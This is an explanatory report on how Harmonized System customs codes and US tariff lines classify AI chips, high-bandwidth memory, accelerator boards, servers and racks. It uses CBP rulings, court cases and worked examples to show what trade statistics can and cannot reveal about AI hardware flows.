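# Customs Codes for Chips and What Trade Data Can Show About AI Hardware

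## How a shipped chip becomes a trade statistic

A customs code is a number that a trader writes on a declaration to tell customs what kind of good is crossing the border. Nearly all countries take their codes from one list, the Harmonized System (HS), maintained by the intergovernmental World Customs Organization (WCO). Statistical offices add up the declarations under each code and publish the totals as trade statistics.

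Trade statistics are among the few public records of where AI hardware goes. This hardware is mainly AI accelerators, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, together with the memory, boards and servers around them. Makers and buyers of accelerators disclose little about individual deliveries, but many customs authorities publish figures by month and by trading partner. However, nobody designed the customs codes for AI. An accelerator shares its code with many other processors, and its code changes as it goes from chip to board to server.

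### Reading a code digit by digit

More than 200 countries and economies use the HS, and it covers over 98% of merchandise trade, according to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. The list has more than 5,000 product groups, each with a six-digit code, and each further pair of digits narrows the group. The table below takes apart one full US code, 8542.31.0040. Its descriptions shorten those in chapter 85 of the 2026 US tariff schedule, USITC's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*. (USITC is the US International Trade Commission, the federal agency that publishes the schedule.)

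| Digits | Level | Goods | Who defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Chapter | Electrical machinery and equipment | WCO |
| 8542 | Heading | Electronic integrated circuits (chips) and their parts | WCO |
| 8542.31 | Subheading | Processors and controllers, with or without memory and other circuits | WCO |
| 8542.31.00 | US duty line | The same goods: the zeros mean that the US has not divided them further for duty | US |
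| 8542.31.0040 | US statistical line | Graphics processing units, counted by number | US |

Countries share only the first six digits of a customs code, as set by treaty. Article 3 of the WCO's *International Convention on the Harmonized Commodity Description and Coding System* (1983) requires each party to use every heading and subheading unchanged. Each party must also publish its trade figures at the six-digit level, unless commercial confidentiality or national security prevents it. A country may add its own digits only after the sixth. Subheading 8542.31 should therefore cover the same goods in South Korean and US statistics, while the ending 0040 is specific to the US schedule. The WCO's *Position of Contracting Parties to the Harmonized System Convention* (2026) lists 163 parties. Taiwan and some other places use the system without having joined the convention.

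The Harmonized System Committee, in which each party has one vote, interprets the list. When two countries disagree about a code, the committee can recommend one, but its recommendation binds them only if they agreed in advance to accept it, so customs authorities can and do put the same product under different codes. The committee also prepares a new edition every five or six years. The current edition dates from 2022, and the next, with 5,852 subheadings, takes effect on 1 January 2028. The changes that the WCO's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026) describes at length concern vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste.

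National lines can change faster. In the US, a joint committee of USITC, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Census Bureau revises the statistical lines twice a year. According to USITC's *484(f) Committee*, a new line should typically cover $1 million of trade a year, must have a description that customs can apply, and must have at least three importers or exporters reporting shipments under it in an average month. The three-firm minimum protects confidential business data, and it also rules out a line for a product that only one or two firms ship. The July 2026 changes, listed in USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*, added a line for certified organic vodka but left the codes for chips, computers and computer parts unchanged.

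### From declaration to monthly total

In an invented example, a server maker in Texas buys 500 packaged GPUs from a supplier in Taiwan at $20,000 each. The supplier files an export declaration in Taiwan that lists a Taiwanese code, a value, a quantity and a destination. When the goods reach the US, the importer, or a customs broker acting for it, files a second declaration that lists the ten-digit US code, a value of $10 million, a quantity of 500, the goods' country of origin and the country they were shipped from.

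Customs officers accept most declarations as filed, but they can ask for invoices, inspect the goods or change the code. An importer in doubt can request a ruling. For instance, Pegatron Technology Texas wrote to CBP about an AI server rack on 16 March 2026, and CBP replied on 31 March with *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA)* (2026).

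The Census Bureau then adds $10 million and 500 units to that month's US imports from Taiwan under 8542.31.0040, and publishes the total without naming the firms. The tariff schedule divides imports into about 14,000 classes, according to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Exporters can use a separate list, Schedule B, which the Census Bureau administers. Both lists are based on the HS, so their codes for a product match for the first six digits but may differ after that.

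How carefully a trader chooses a code depends largely on the duty it carries. Every line under 8542.31.00 is free of ordinary duty for most countries of origin, so an importer who declares a GPU under the neighbouring line for "other" processors saves no ordinary duty. That alone is a reason to expect more errors in the last digits than in the first six.

Importers sometimes go to court over a product's code when the tariff depends on it. *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a dispute over circuit boards for cryptocurrency mining. The US government argued that they belonged in 8543.90, a residual category for parts of electrical machines. The Court of International Trade put them in 8473.30, which covers parts of computers, because they work only when connected to a machine with a central processor.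 The court still denied the importer two exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods, because those exclusions cover boards with graphics functions and the mining boards cannot render images.

A US chip tariff of January 2026 created another incentive, tied to performance. The CBP notice set a 25% duty on chips in two narrow performance bands and on goods containing them. One band covers chips with a total processing performance (trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation) of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. Semiconductor goods outside the bands were not subject to the extra duty, and goods for use in large US data centres had a separate tariff line. Importers declare these lines in addition to the ordinary code, so the duty on two shipments under the same HS code could be very different.

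Exporters seldom pay duty. They want quick clearance and, for controlled chips, to avoid questions about export licences, which gives a few of them a motive to make false declarations.

### The physical stages of AI hardware

Customs classifies a good by the form it is in when it crosses the border. An accelerator takes several forms on its way to a data centre, often in different countries.

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Blank wafers are classified under heading 3818, among chemicals for electronics. Until July 2026, the US counted wafers for chips and solar cells in the same residual line. USITC then gave the round wafers used in chipmaking a separate line, 3818.00.0040, measured in kilograms. Once a factory has built circuits on a wafer, both the wafer and the chips cut from it are classified under heading 8542.

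Next, the packager mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and encloses them as one component. HBM consists of memory chips piled on top of one another so that data can reach the processor quickly. Heading 8542 can cover such a component because its legal definition, in the schedule that USITC publishes, includes "multichip" circuits, which are two or more interconnected chips joined so that they are in practice inseparable. A good that meets the definition is classified under 8542 ahead of almost any other heading it might fit.

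An assembler then solders the package to a circuit board with power regulation and connectors. The resulting module or card is usually no longer classified under heading 8542. CBP's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) placed a finished graphics unit in 8473.30, the subheading for computer parts and accessories. A server, which combines boards, central processors, memory and a chassis, is classified with computers in heading 8471.

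Large AI systems now often ship as whole racks. The product in the Pegatron ruling was a GB300 NVL72, designed by Nvidia. CBP described the rack as holding 18 trays, each with two central processors and four GPUs, along with cooling, power and networking equipment. It classified the whole rack, with its 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, under a single code, 8471.50.0150.

The stage at which a chip crosses the border affects the unit count as well as the code. Seventy-two GPUs that enter the US as loose chips add 72 units to heading 8542, but if they arrive inside one rack, they add a single unit to heading 8471, at a price that also covers the cooling and cables. Adding the two codes together across all countries can also count a chip's value twice. If Taiwan exports a chip to Mexico, and a Mexican plant builds it into a server for a US customer, trade statistics record the chip's value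 first under 8542 and then, as part of the server's value, under 8471.

### Whose record, and at what value

In trade statistics, the *reporter* is the country whose authorities supply the record, and the *partner* is the other country they name in it. In Taiwan's record of the 500 GPUs, Taiwan is the reporter and the US is the partner, while the US import record reverses the roles. Each record is *mirror data* for the other because it is a second account of the same flow. Mirror data can also stand in for countries that publish no trade data, as in Trade Map, a database of the International Trade Centre in Geneva. However, mirror data may not show the true origin of goods that pass through a third country.

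A good's *country of origin* is where it comes from under the importing country's rules of origin, and its *country of consignment* is where it was shipped from. According to UN Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, UN guidelines recommend that import statistics record both, with origin first, and that export statistics record the last destination known when the goods leave. A *re-export* is the export of a foreign good in the same state as when it was imported. UN Comtrade includes re-exports in a country's total exports, so a trading hub can be a large exporter of chips it does not make.

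In an example from UN Comtrade, when US goods reach Germany through the UK, Germany records an import of US origin with the UK as second partner. The UK records an import from the US and a re-export to Germany. The US exporter probably names the UK as the destination, in which case US export statistics don't show that the goods went to Germany. When goods pass through several intermediate countries, UN Comtrade advises recording the first one after the exporting country, which leaves the others out of the data.

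Countries record the value of traded goods on two bases. *FOB* (free on board) is the price of the goods plus the cost of bringing them to the exporting country's border, and most countries use it for exports. *CIF* (cost, insurance and freight) also includes transport and insurance to the importing country's border, and is the recommended basis for imports. If flying the 500 GPUs to Texas and insuring them costs $40,000, the shipment is worth $10 million FOB and $10.04 million CIF, a gap of 0.4%. The gap is wider for heavy goods such as racks. For exports, the US uses a variant called "free alongside ship", which excludes the cost of loading, according to the archived US glossary *Definitions Imports and Exports*.

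### Where the data are

The sources differ in how finely they divide goods and how soon they appear.

| Source | Coverage | Finest detail | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Comtrade | Most countries, as each reports | Six digits; longer codes for some countries | From under a month; some countries send only annual data |
| National customs portals | One reporter each | National lines of 8 to 11 digits, usually monthly | Usually weeks |
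| US Census Bureau and USITC DataWeb | The US | Ten digits, monthly | Normally about five weeks |
| BACI | Most countries, reconciled | Six digits, annual | More than a year |
| Commercial shipment records | Firms in selected countries | Single shipments | Often days or weeks |

UN Comtrade is the usual starting point for comparisons between countries. It contains only official figures, from 193 reporting countries and territories by the World Bank's count, and adds new data as they arrive. A "world" total for a recent month can therefore leave out countries that have yet to report. The standard tables give codes only to six digits. Separate tariff-line files stay closer to what each country submitted. According to UN Comtrade, some of these files include longer national codes, and the files are not checked for outliers or filled in with estimates of missing quantities. This makes them better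 for calculating unit values (value divided by quantity), but users have to clean the data themselves.

The Census Bureau's database and DataWeb, USITC's free query tool, draw on the same US trade records. DataWeb users can save a query and receive the results by email each month. The tool provides eight-digit data only for imports because, according to USITC, the eight-digit codes have no official standing for exports.

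CEPII, a French research institute in international economics, produces BACI by reconciling the exporter's and importer's figures from UN Comtrade into one value for each product, pair of countries and year. Analysts then don't have to choose between two conflicting records, but they have to wait longer for the data. A release early in one year usually ends with data from two years earlier.

Company names don't appear in any of these sources. UN Comtrade also omits shipment dates and ports, and treats the identity of buyers and sellers as confidential. Commercial vendors sell some of these details, taken from bills of lading, the receipts that carriers issue for cargo. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a trade-data platform, bills of lading list the exporter, importer, goods, quantity, route and means of transport. For the US, the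 records that vendors resell come mainly from ships' manifests, but most accelerators travel by air.

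## Which codes cover chips themselves

Heading 8542 covers integrated circuits traded on their own, so it is a natural place to start looking for AI chips in trade data. The table below shows how many US statistical lines fall under each of its five subheadings, counted from USITC's *Chapter 85 Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*.

| Subheading | Goods | US lines | AI hardware it can include |
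|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | 13 | Accelerators, with or without memory in the same package; central processors |
| 8542.32 | Memories | 9 | HBM traded on its own; ordinary memory chips for servers |
| 8542.33 | Amplifiers | 1 | Minor supporting chips |
| 8542.39 | Other circuits, such as radio transceivers, filters and data converters | 7 | Supporting chips, such as those that regulate power |
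| 8542.90 | Parts of integrated circuits | 1 | Parts for chips of any kind |

Accelerators and their memory belong in the first two subheadings, along with every other processor and memory chip in world trade.

### The legal definition of a chip

The notes at the start of an HS chapter have legal force, and many close cases depend on them. Note 12 to chapter 85, which the US schedule reproduces, lists four kinds of integrated circuit.

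- A *monolithic* circuit is an ordinary single chip. Its transistors, resistors and other elements sit in and on one piece of semiconductor material and are inseparable.
- A *hybrid* circuit joins chips or transistors to passive elements, such as resistors and capacitors, on a single insulating base. The passive elements are thin or thick films.
- A *multichip* circuit joins two or more monolithic circuits and may contain no other circuit elements.
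- A *multi-component* circuit joins one or more circuits of the other three kinds to at least one component from a list that includes capacitors, resistors, inductors and silicon-based sensors. It must form a single body, of a kind that an assembler mounts on a circuit board through pins, solder balls or similar contacts.

A stack of HBM fits the multichip definition, and so would a GPU package that held only processor chips and HBM. However, makers of large processors commonly add small capacitors to the package to steady the power supply, and even one capacitor rules out the multichip definition. The package must then qualify as a multi-component circuit, which it probably does, because capacitors are on the list and the package mounts on a board as one component. Both definitions fall under heading 8542, and the six-digit code is the same under either because the subheadings are based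 on what a circuit does.

Heading 8542 takes precedence over every other heading except 8523, which includes flash storage devices. The notes define these as flash memory chips on a printed circuit board, in a housing with a connecting socket. A solid-state drive can meet this definition, so memory chips may move from heading 8542 to heading 8523 when a factory builds them into a drive.

### Diodes, solar cells and sensors

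Heading 8541 covers semiconductor devices other than integrated circuits. Its subheadings include diodes, transistors, light-emitting diodes, solar cells, semiconductor-based sensors and mounted piezoelectric crystals. Finished solar panels also fall under this heading, in 8541.43, so a "semiconductors" total that adds 8541 to 8542 moves with the solar trade as well as the chip trade. The heading includes no AI accelerators, so an analyst interested in AI can leave it out.

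Data for heading 8541 is likely to show a break in 2022, because that year's edition widened the heading to include semiconductor-based transducers (sensors, actuators, resonators and oscillators). A correlation table, which matches the codes of two editions, from the Cyprus Ministry of Finance lists 29 headings from which goods may have moved into 8541 as a result, with a note that there may be others. They include 8473, which covers computer parts, and 8517, which covers telephones and network equipment. Part of any jump in 8541 between 2021 and 2022 may therefore be due to reclassification.

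Under 8541, the US tariff schedule has separate lines for unfinished diodes and transistors ("unmounted chips, dice and wafers"). It has no such lines under 8542, so a bare processor die (a chip cut from the wafer but not yet enclosed) can share a line with a finished package worth many times as much.

### What the six digits leave out

Subheading 8542.31 doesn't distinguish processors by process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, which largely determines transistor density), speed or use. A washing machine controller has the same six-digit code as a data-centre GPU. Two GPUs on opposite sides of an export-control threshold also share this code, because the HS doesn't classify chips by total processing performance.

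Suppose that in one month a country imports the 500 GPUs from the earlier example, worth $10 million, and 10 million simple controllers at $1 each, also worth $10 million. The record for 8542.31 shows $20 million, about 10 million units and a unit value of $2, far below the price of a GPU. If GPU imports double the next month and controller imports stay the same, the recorded value rises by 50% and the unit value reaches $3, but the quantity rises by only 0.005%.

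Trade in accelerators can thus change the value of trade under 8542.31 a lot while barely changing the number of units. A rising unit value is a sign that the mix has shifted towards expensive processors, but not necessarily accelerators, because a new generation of phone processors or server CPUs would have the same effect.

### The US split of July 2024

Until 1 July 2024, US import statistics grouped all processors and controllers under one line, 8542.31.0001. International Trade Today's *ITC Issues Semiannual Revision to 2024 HTS* lists the 13 lines that replaced it. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the descriptions and is not part of the schedule.

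| US line | Goods | AI hardware likely to be there |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31.0015 to 0030 | Controllers: 8-bit, 16-bit, 32-bit and other | Little |
| 8542.31.0035 | Digital signal processors, which handle sound, radio and similar signals | Little |
| 8542.31.0040 | Graphics processing units (GPUs) | Data-centre GPUs, mixed with GPUs for games and design |
| 8542.31.0045 | Central processing units (CPUs) | Server CPUs, mixed with those for personal computers |
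| 8542.31.0050 | Other processors | Accelerators that are not GPUs, such as Google's tensor processing units |
| 8542.31.0055 to 0065 | Programmable logic, whose circuits the buyer configures | Some specialised accelerators |
| 8542.31.0070 | Systems on a chip, which combine a processor with other functions | Mainly chips for phones and other devices |
| 8542.31.0075 | Other processors and controllers | Uncertain |

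The GPU line comes closest to a code for AI chips, but even if every importer declared correctly, it would include GPUs for games and leave out accelerators of other designs. The border between the lines is also unclear. USITC defines "microprocessor" and several types of memory in its statistical notes to heading 8542, but not "graphics processing unit". An importer of an AI processor that can't produce images has to decide whether to declare it as a GPU, an "other" processor or a system on a chip. Under the trade court's reasoning about cryptocurrency-mining boards, such a processor would not belong in the GPU line, although the court was not interpreting that line.

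US subheading 8542.31.00 has only 13 statistical lines in use, so a shortage of code numbers does not explain the lack of detail. USITC's *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026) notes that one US subheading for medicines has more than 70. Lines based on memory bandwidth or computing speed could be added under 8542.31.00 if someone requests them and the goods meet the conditions for a new line.

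The split also limits comparisons over time. The US published no separate figure for GPU imports before July 2024, so the first year-on-year comparison for that line is between July 2024 and July 2025. For a longer series, an analyst has to add the 13 lines together to match the old total, which mixes GPUs with controllers.

The same revision split 8542.39.0001, the line for other circuits, and left 8542.39.0060 as the residual line. By 2026, two lines had replaced 0060 in the schedule, 0070 for certain circuits with adjustable performance and 0090 for the rest. An analyst still running a query saved in 2024 for 0060 would see trade fall to zero, even though only the code had changed.

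### Why the GPU line undercounts

The line's low import totals are a larger problem than its definition. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in AI data centres, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips for it under contract. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Federal Reserve Board economists, found that US imports under 8542.31.0040 were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. The paper doesn't give a figure for the gap.

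They say one plausible explanation is that many GPUs are already inside graphics cards or servers when they leave the exporting country. These goods enter the US under codes for computers and computer parts. The size of the trade in those goods fits this explanation. De Soyres and colleagues put trade between Taiwan and the US under three such subheadings at roughly $13 billion in July 2025.

The design of the January 2026 chip tariff fits this too. CBP told importers that the 25% duty applies to goods in the same three subheadings, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, if they meet the performance criteria. Leaving the heading for chips out of a tariff on advanced AI chips makes sense if the chips normally arrive on boards or in machines.

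Other causes may contribute. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia's customers worldwide, and a GPU that goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Europe or Japan never enters the US. Some importers may also declare loose GPUs under a neighbouring duty-free line. An analyst can look for this error in unit values. If a line normally contains a million processors a month at $10 each, 500 misfiled GPUs at $20,000 each would double both its value and its unit value. A sudden jump like that in the line for "other" processors would suggest misfiling, although a large shipment of accelerators that belong there would look the same.

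The undercount affects trends as well as levels. If a US factory starts mounting 500 GPUs a month on boards that used to arrive complete from Taiwan, imports under 8542.31.0040 rise by 500 a month, but the number of GPUs reaching the country does not change. Growth in the line can therefore come from more assembly in the US, more demand for GPUs or both. At most, the line shows how many GPUs enter the US as separate chips. De Soyres and colleagues left all of 8542.31 out of their measure of AI-related trade and used the three computer subheadings instead.

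### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a form of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the type of chip most computers use as working memory. Subheading 8542.32 covers memories regardless of how the chips are arranged, so a stack of HBM traded on its own belongs there.

The US divides DRAM only by capacity. Its top line, 8542.32.0036, covers everything over 1 gigabit. A 24-gigabyte HBM stack (192 gigabits) falls in this line, but so does an ordinary 16-gigabit laptop chip. The thresholds date from a time when a gigabit was a lot of memory for one chip, and they no longer make any distinction that matters for AI.

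South Korea's export records are more useful. Two of the three main makers of HBM, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and TSMC packages many of the leading accelerators in Taiwan. Much of the world's HBM therefore has to go from South Korea to Taiwan to be packaged with a processor, and South Korean exports to Taiwan under 8542.32 should include it.

South Korea's memory exports to Taiwan also include ordinary DRAM and flash memory for Taiwan's many electronics firms, and memory prices swing widely. Suppose that South Korea exports $1 billion of memory to Taiwan in a month, of which $600 million is HBM. If the price of the other memory then rises by 50%, while quantities and the price of HBM stay the same, exports rise to $1.2 billion. An analyst who attributed the whole increase to HBM would report that HBM exports had grown by a third, when they had not changed.

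Comparing South Korea's memory exports to Taiwan with its memory exports to countries that package no accelerators is a partial check on whether HBM explains the growth in exports to Taiwan. If both grow equally fast, prices or general demand are the likelier cause. If the exports to Taiwan grow faster for many months, HBM becomes a better explanation. Value per kilogram is less helpful because it rises both when the mix shifts towards HBM and when ordinary memory becomes more expensive.

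National lines can narrow the flow, depending on what they separate. A line for DRAM would exclude flash memory, and one for multichip memories would exclude single chips but still include the packages of several memory chips used in phones. An HBM stack is both DRAM and a multichip circuit, so it could fit either description. Only a line specific to HBM would measure it directly. Before using a South Korean national line as a proxy for HBM, an analyst needs to establish which line the makers declare and what else they ship under it.

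Even a perfect South Korean line would miss HBM stacks made in other countries and stacks that reach Taiwan through a third country that South Korea recorded as the destination.

Once TSMC has packaged the memory with a processor, trade data no longer show it separately. The whole package takes the processor's code, 8542.31. Suppose that each of the 500 GPUs in the earlier example contains eight HBM stacks, worth $3,000 in total, all from South Korea. The two export records would then look like this:

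| Record | Code | Units | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's exports to Taiwan | 8542.32 | 4,000 | $1.5 million |
| Taiwan's exports to the US | 8542.31 | 500 | $10 million |

Adding the two records gives 4,500 units and $11.5 million, although the finished goods are 500 packages worth $10 million. The total counts the $1.5 million of memory twice under heading 8542. The Taiwanese record doesn't show how many stacks each package holds, which generation of HBM they are, or that they came from South Korea. Two GPUs with the same processor and very different amounts of memory would differ only in price in these records.

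### What changes in 2028

A change to any of these codes in the 2028 edition of the HS would break the data series that analysts build on them. The new edition will keep headings 8541, 8542 and 8486 (chipmaking equipment). The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* counts six new headings and five deleted ones. Thomson Reuters' *WCO 2028 amendment* (2026) lists the same number of heading-level changes, all of which concern seafood, dietary supplements, vaccines and headgear.

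The contents of the three semiconductor headings could still change. The new edition also creates 428 subheadings, deletes 172, and changes some of the legal notes. Neither overview mentions chips, but neither lists all of these amendments. Chapter 85 does change in at least one place, since electric toothbrushes get their own subheading, 8509.50. Finding out whether anything changes within the semiconductor headings requires checking the text of the amendments.

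The quickest way to check whether 8542.31 changes is to look it up in the WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022 – 2028*, which list only subheadings that are new or whose number or scope changes. The second of the two tables starts from the 2022 codes. If 8542.31 is missing from its left-hand column, the subheading covers the same goods in both editions. If it appears with the prefix "ex", only some of its goods go to the 2028 code beside it, and past totals can't be split to match the new codes. If it appears without the prefix, all its goods go to a single 2028 code. That code may also include goods from other 2022 subheadings, which the first table would show.

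The tables have no legal status. For a few goods, the WCO lists several 2022 codes because its members disagreed on how to classify them and the Harmonized System Committee had not ruled. For these goods, the break in the data will differ from country to country.

US data need a second check because the ten-digit codes can change even when the six-digit codes do not. The USITC has posted the WCO amendments and its own proposed changes to the US schedule, with provisional tables that link the proposed codes to the current ones. It expects to send its recommendations to the President in December 2026.

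## Which codes cover AI accelerators on boards, in servers and in racks

Most AI accelerators cross borders on a circuit board or inside a server, so heading 8542 does not cover them. A board that carries a GPU, voltage regulators and connectors is not one of the four kinds of integrated circuit in the legal notes. The three subheadings below cover most of this trade.

| Subheading | Description, shortened | AI hardware it can include | Other goods in it |
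|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers, with or without one or two of storage, input and output units in the same housing | AI servers, the trays inside a rack, whole racks | Ordinary servers; desktop computers shipped without a screen or keyboard |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Accelerator boards and boxes that count as units | Control and adapter units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics and accelerator cards; server chassis without processors | Motherboards, memory modules, computer cases |

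### How the law separates a machine, a unit and a part

The HS calls a computer an "automatic data processing machine". Under Note 6(A) to chapter 84, which was Note 5(A) before the 2022 edition, such a machine must be able to do four things:

- store a program and the data it needs to run
- be freely programmed as the user requires
- do the arithmetic that the user specifies
- run a program without human help, changing course by logical decision along the way.

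In the US disputes over machines built with GPUs, the only issue was whether the machines were freely programmable. US courts treat a machine as freely programmable if people can write applications for it, it puts no artificial limits on those applications, and it accepts new ones that let users handle data as they need.

A *unit* is a separate piece of a computer system, such as an external drive. Under Note 6(C), it must be of a kind used only or mainly in computer systems, connect to the central processor directly or through other units, and exchange data in a form the system can use. A unit belongs in heading 8471 even when it is shipped separately from the rest of the system.

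A *part or accessory* belongs in heading 8473 if it is suitable for use only or mainly with computers or the office machines in neighbouring headings. Heading 8473 usually applies only when no other heading covers the component. Under Note 2 to section XVI, the HS section containing chapters 84 and 85, a component belongs in its own heading if it has one. A loose GPU therefore stays in heading 8542 even though it is useless outside a computer, and a component that qualifies as a unit goes in 8471 rather than 8473.

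Accelerator cards fit this scheme badly. A card plugs into a computer, exchanges data with the computer's central processor and has no other use, so on a plain reading it meets the conditions for a unit. But it is also a part or an accessory in the everyday sense, and this overlap probably causes much of the disagreement over codes for accelerator boards.

### Boxes and cards that depend on a host computer

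SambaNova Systems, a US maker of AI hardware, asked CBP in September 2022 about a rack-mounted box that speeds up AI work for a host server. The finished box contains two of the company's own processors. SambaNova imported the box from China without its processors, memory, firmware and interface cards, which were added in the US.

*The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (CBP, 2022) classifies the box as a part because it could not operate as imported, though CBP accepted that a working box would meet the conditions for a unit. The importer had proposed 8473.30.1180, the US line for printed circuit assemblies. CBP chose 8473.30.5100, for other parts, because a chassis with fans, power supplies and several boards is more than a circuit assembly.

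The code for this product thus depends on where the maker installs the processors. Suppose a finished box is worth $100,000 and the empty chassis $10,000. If the maker moves installation from China to the US, the value recorded under the three subheadings falls by 90%, even though the same number of AI machines go into service. The processors may then appear under 8542.31, or not appear in US import data at all if a US factory made them.

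In 2025, CBP ruled that an external graphics box from Taiwan belongs in the same tariff line as SambaNova's empty chassis, although the box is a complete, working product. It adds an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics processor to a laptop or desktop computer for games, image generation and other AI work, and has its own Ethernet, display and data ports. It seems to meet the conditions for a unit about as well as SambaNova's finished product would, since it also connects to a host computer and exchanges data with it. CBP did not explain why it treated the box as a part or accessory, and it did not mention Note 6(C) in the ruling.

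The most detailed public reasoning about an accelerator board comes from *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, a dispute over cryptocurrency-mining boards that Judge Lisa Wang decided on 27 January 2026. Atlas Power, a large cryptocurrency miner, had imported Nvidia's CMP 170HX boards from China in late 2021. The board's hardware closely resembles that of an AI accelerator card. Each board has 8 gigabytes of memory and a GPU of the GA100 design, which Nvidia also used in its A100 data-centre accelerator.

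Both sides had a financial stake in the code. CBP had accepted the declared line, 8473.30.1180, and charged the 25% tariff on Chinese goods. Atlas Power agreed with the line but wanted a refund under three exclusions that covered only goods in that line. In court, the government instead argued for the residual line 8543.90.68, where none of the exclusions would apply.

The court asked whether the board was a part or an accessory, whether the machine it served was a computer, and whether the board was mainly used with such machines. The tariff schedule does not define "part" or "accessory", so Wang used dictionary definitions. The board is a part because it cannot compute anything until it is connected to a machine with a central processor. It could also count as an accessory because it makes that machine more effective.

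Atlas Power's servers ran a version of Linux that a supplier had customised for mining. The government's main argument was that the servers could do nothing else and were not freely programmable. But its own expert witness testified that the owner could replace the operating system, and that the boards would not stop a computer from running a spreadsheet. Wang concluded that the servers were computers. Because the boards work only in a computer's expansion slot, their principal use was with computers. That put the boards in 8473.30 and ruled out the residual line, which applies only when no other line describes the goods more specifically.

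Wang wrote that she had considered other codes and found no alternative, but she did not discuss Note 6(C) in the opinion. Neither side had argued that the board was a unit of heading 8471. The decision therefore strongly supports 8473.30 over 8543.90, but gives weaker support for choosing it over 8471.80.

Atlas Power still lost its refund. Besides the two graphics exclusions, it had claimed one for "unfinished logic boards", arguing that the boards arrived without drivers and with inadequate firmware. The court agreed that they were logic boards but not that they were unfinished, because they had all their physical components and working firmware. The later update only made them mine faster, and the drivers belonged on the host computer. The exclusions would have distinguished between boards with the same ten-digit code by what they do, but trade statistics do not make that distinction,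 however the court rules.

CBP had reached a different result for a complete mining machine in *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3029-18-100036; Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020). The machine held eight ordinary Nvidia graphics cards, a control board and fans. CBP found that it was not freely programmable because users could not install or remove programs, although the importer's side said that it ran a form of Linux. It also worked on its own once configured, so it was not a part of a computer. CBP classified it under 8543.70.99, among other electrical machines.

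The two decisions are compatible because Atlas Power's servers could run new software and the 2020 machine could not. Most AI servers pass this test easily, since their owners choose what to run. A sealed device that runs one fixed AI program might fail it, in which case none of the three subheadings would cover an accelerator in that device.

### A rack assembled in Mexico

The code for a complete AI server is less contentious. CBP's March 2026 ruling on Pegatron's GB300 NVL72 rack was mainly about origin, and the agency accepted the importer's code, 8471.50.0150, with little discussion. The code fits the legal text because a computer "system" under 8471.49 must include an input unit, such as a keyboard, and an output unit, such as a screen. This rack has neither, and its users send it work from a separate computer.

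The ruling describes a supply chain in steps:

1. Finished compute trays arrive in Mexico from Taiwan.
2. Workers in Mexico mount 18 of them in a rack with a cooling manifold and fill the manifold with coolant.
3. They add the power module and network switch, run the cables, test the rack and pack it.
4. The rack goes to the US.

Both the tray and the finished rack fall under 8471.50. The same 72 GPUs therefore count as 18 units when they enter Mexico as trays and one unit when they leave as a rack. The rack's value also includes equipment that would have a different code if shipped separately, such as the network switch (normally heading 8517).

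CBP then applied two separate tests of origin. For tariffs that target particular countries, a good originates in the last place where it was *substantially transformed*, meaning that a process gave it a new name, character or use. CBP found that the trays do the essential processing and give the rack its character. Mounting and cabling them in Mexico did not turn them into something new, so the rack's origin for these tariffs is Taiwan.

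The other test was for preferential treatment under the trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA). Under the agreement's general rules, foreign components often have to change tariff code during processing in the region. These trays enter and leave Mexico under the same code, 8471.50, and CBP said the rack did not appear to meet those rules. But the USMCA also has a short list of goods that count as originating in the region whenever they arrive from a member country, and "digital processing units" of 8471.50 are on it. The rack therefore qualified for USMCA treatment, although it still counted as Taiwanese for trade-remedy tariffs.

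The ordinary duty on the rack is zero with or without USMCA treatment. That treatment became valuable in 2025, when the US put additional tariffs on Mexican goods but exempted those that qualified under the agreement. That April, the research firm Bernstein argued that Nvidia's servers from Mexico should be exempt, according to CRN's *Nvidia's Mexico-Made AI Servers Likely Exempt From US Tariffs*. *Are Nvidia's AI datacenter products subject to tariffs?* reported that Bernstein's analysts called this a layman's reading of the agreement and thought the exemption also covered servers that had entered Mexico from elsewhere. CBP's ruling on the Pegatron rack supports that reading for goods in 8471.50.

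The ruling decides origin for tariffs and covers only the product and process the importer described. If the importer also reports Taiwan as the country of origin on its customs entry, the shipment will appear in US statistics as an import from Taiwan and in Mexico's as an export to the US. This is one of several ways trade through Mexico can distort a total.

Some racks are classified outside 8471.50. *The tariff classification, country of origin marking* (2024), a CBP ruling, put a whole cabinet in 8471.70, the subheading for storage units. The cabinet held six servers, a network switch, a power shelf and seven magnetic-tape storage units, and the ruling probably chose 8471.70 because the cabinet's main purpose was storing data. A count based on 8471.50 misses any processors in such a cabinet.

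### Where Nvidia's HGX boards belong

Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs in several forms between the loose chip and the full rack. A DGX is a complete server. An HGX baseboard usually carries eight GPUs and the links between them but no central processor, and server makers build it into their own machines. De Soyres and colleagues list the DGX as an example of 8471.50, the HGX baseboard under 8471.80, and Nvidia's GeForce RTX graphics cards under 8473.30.

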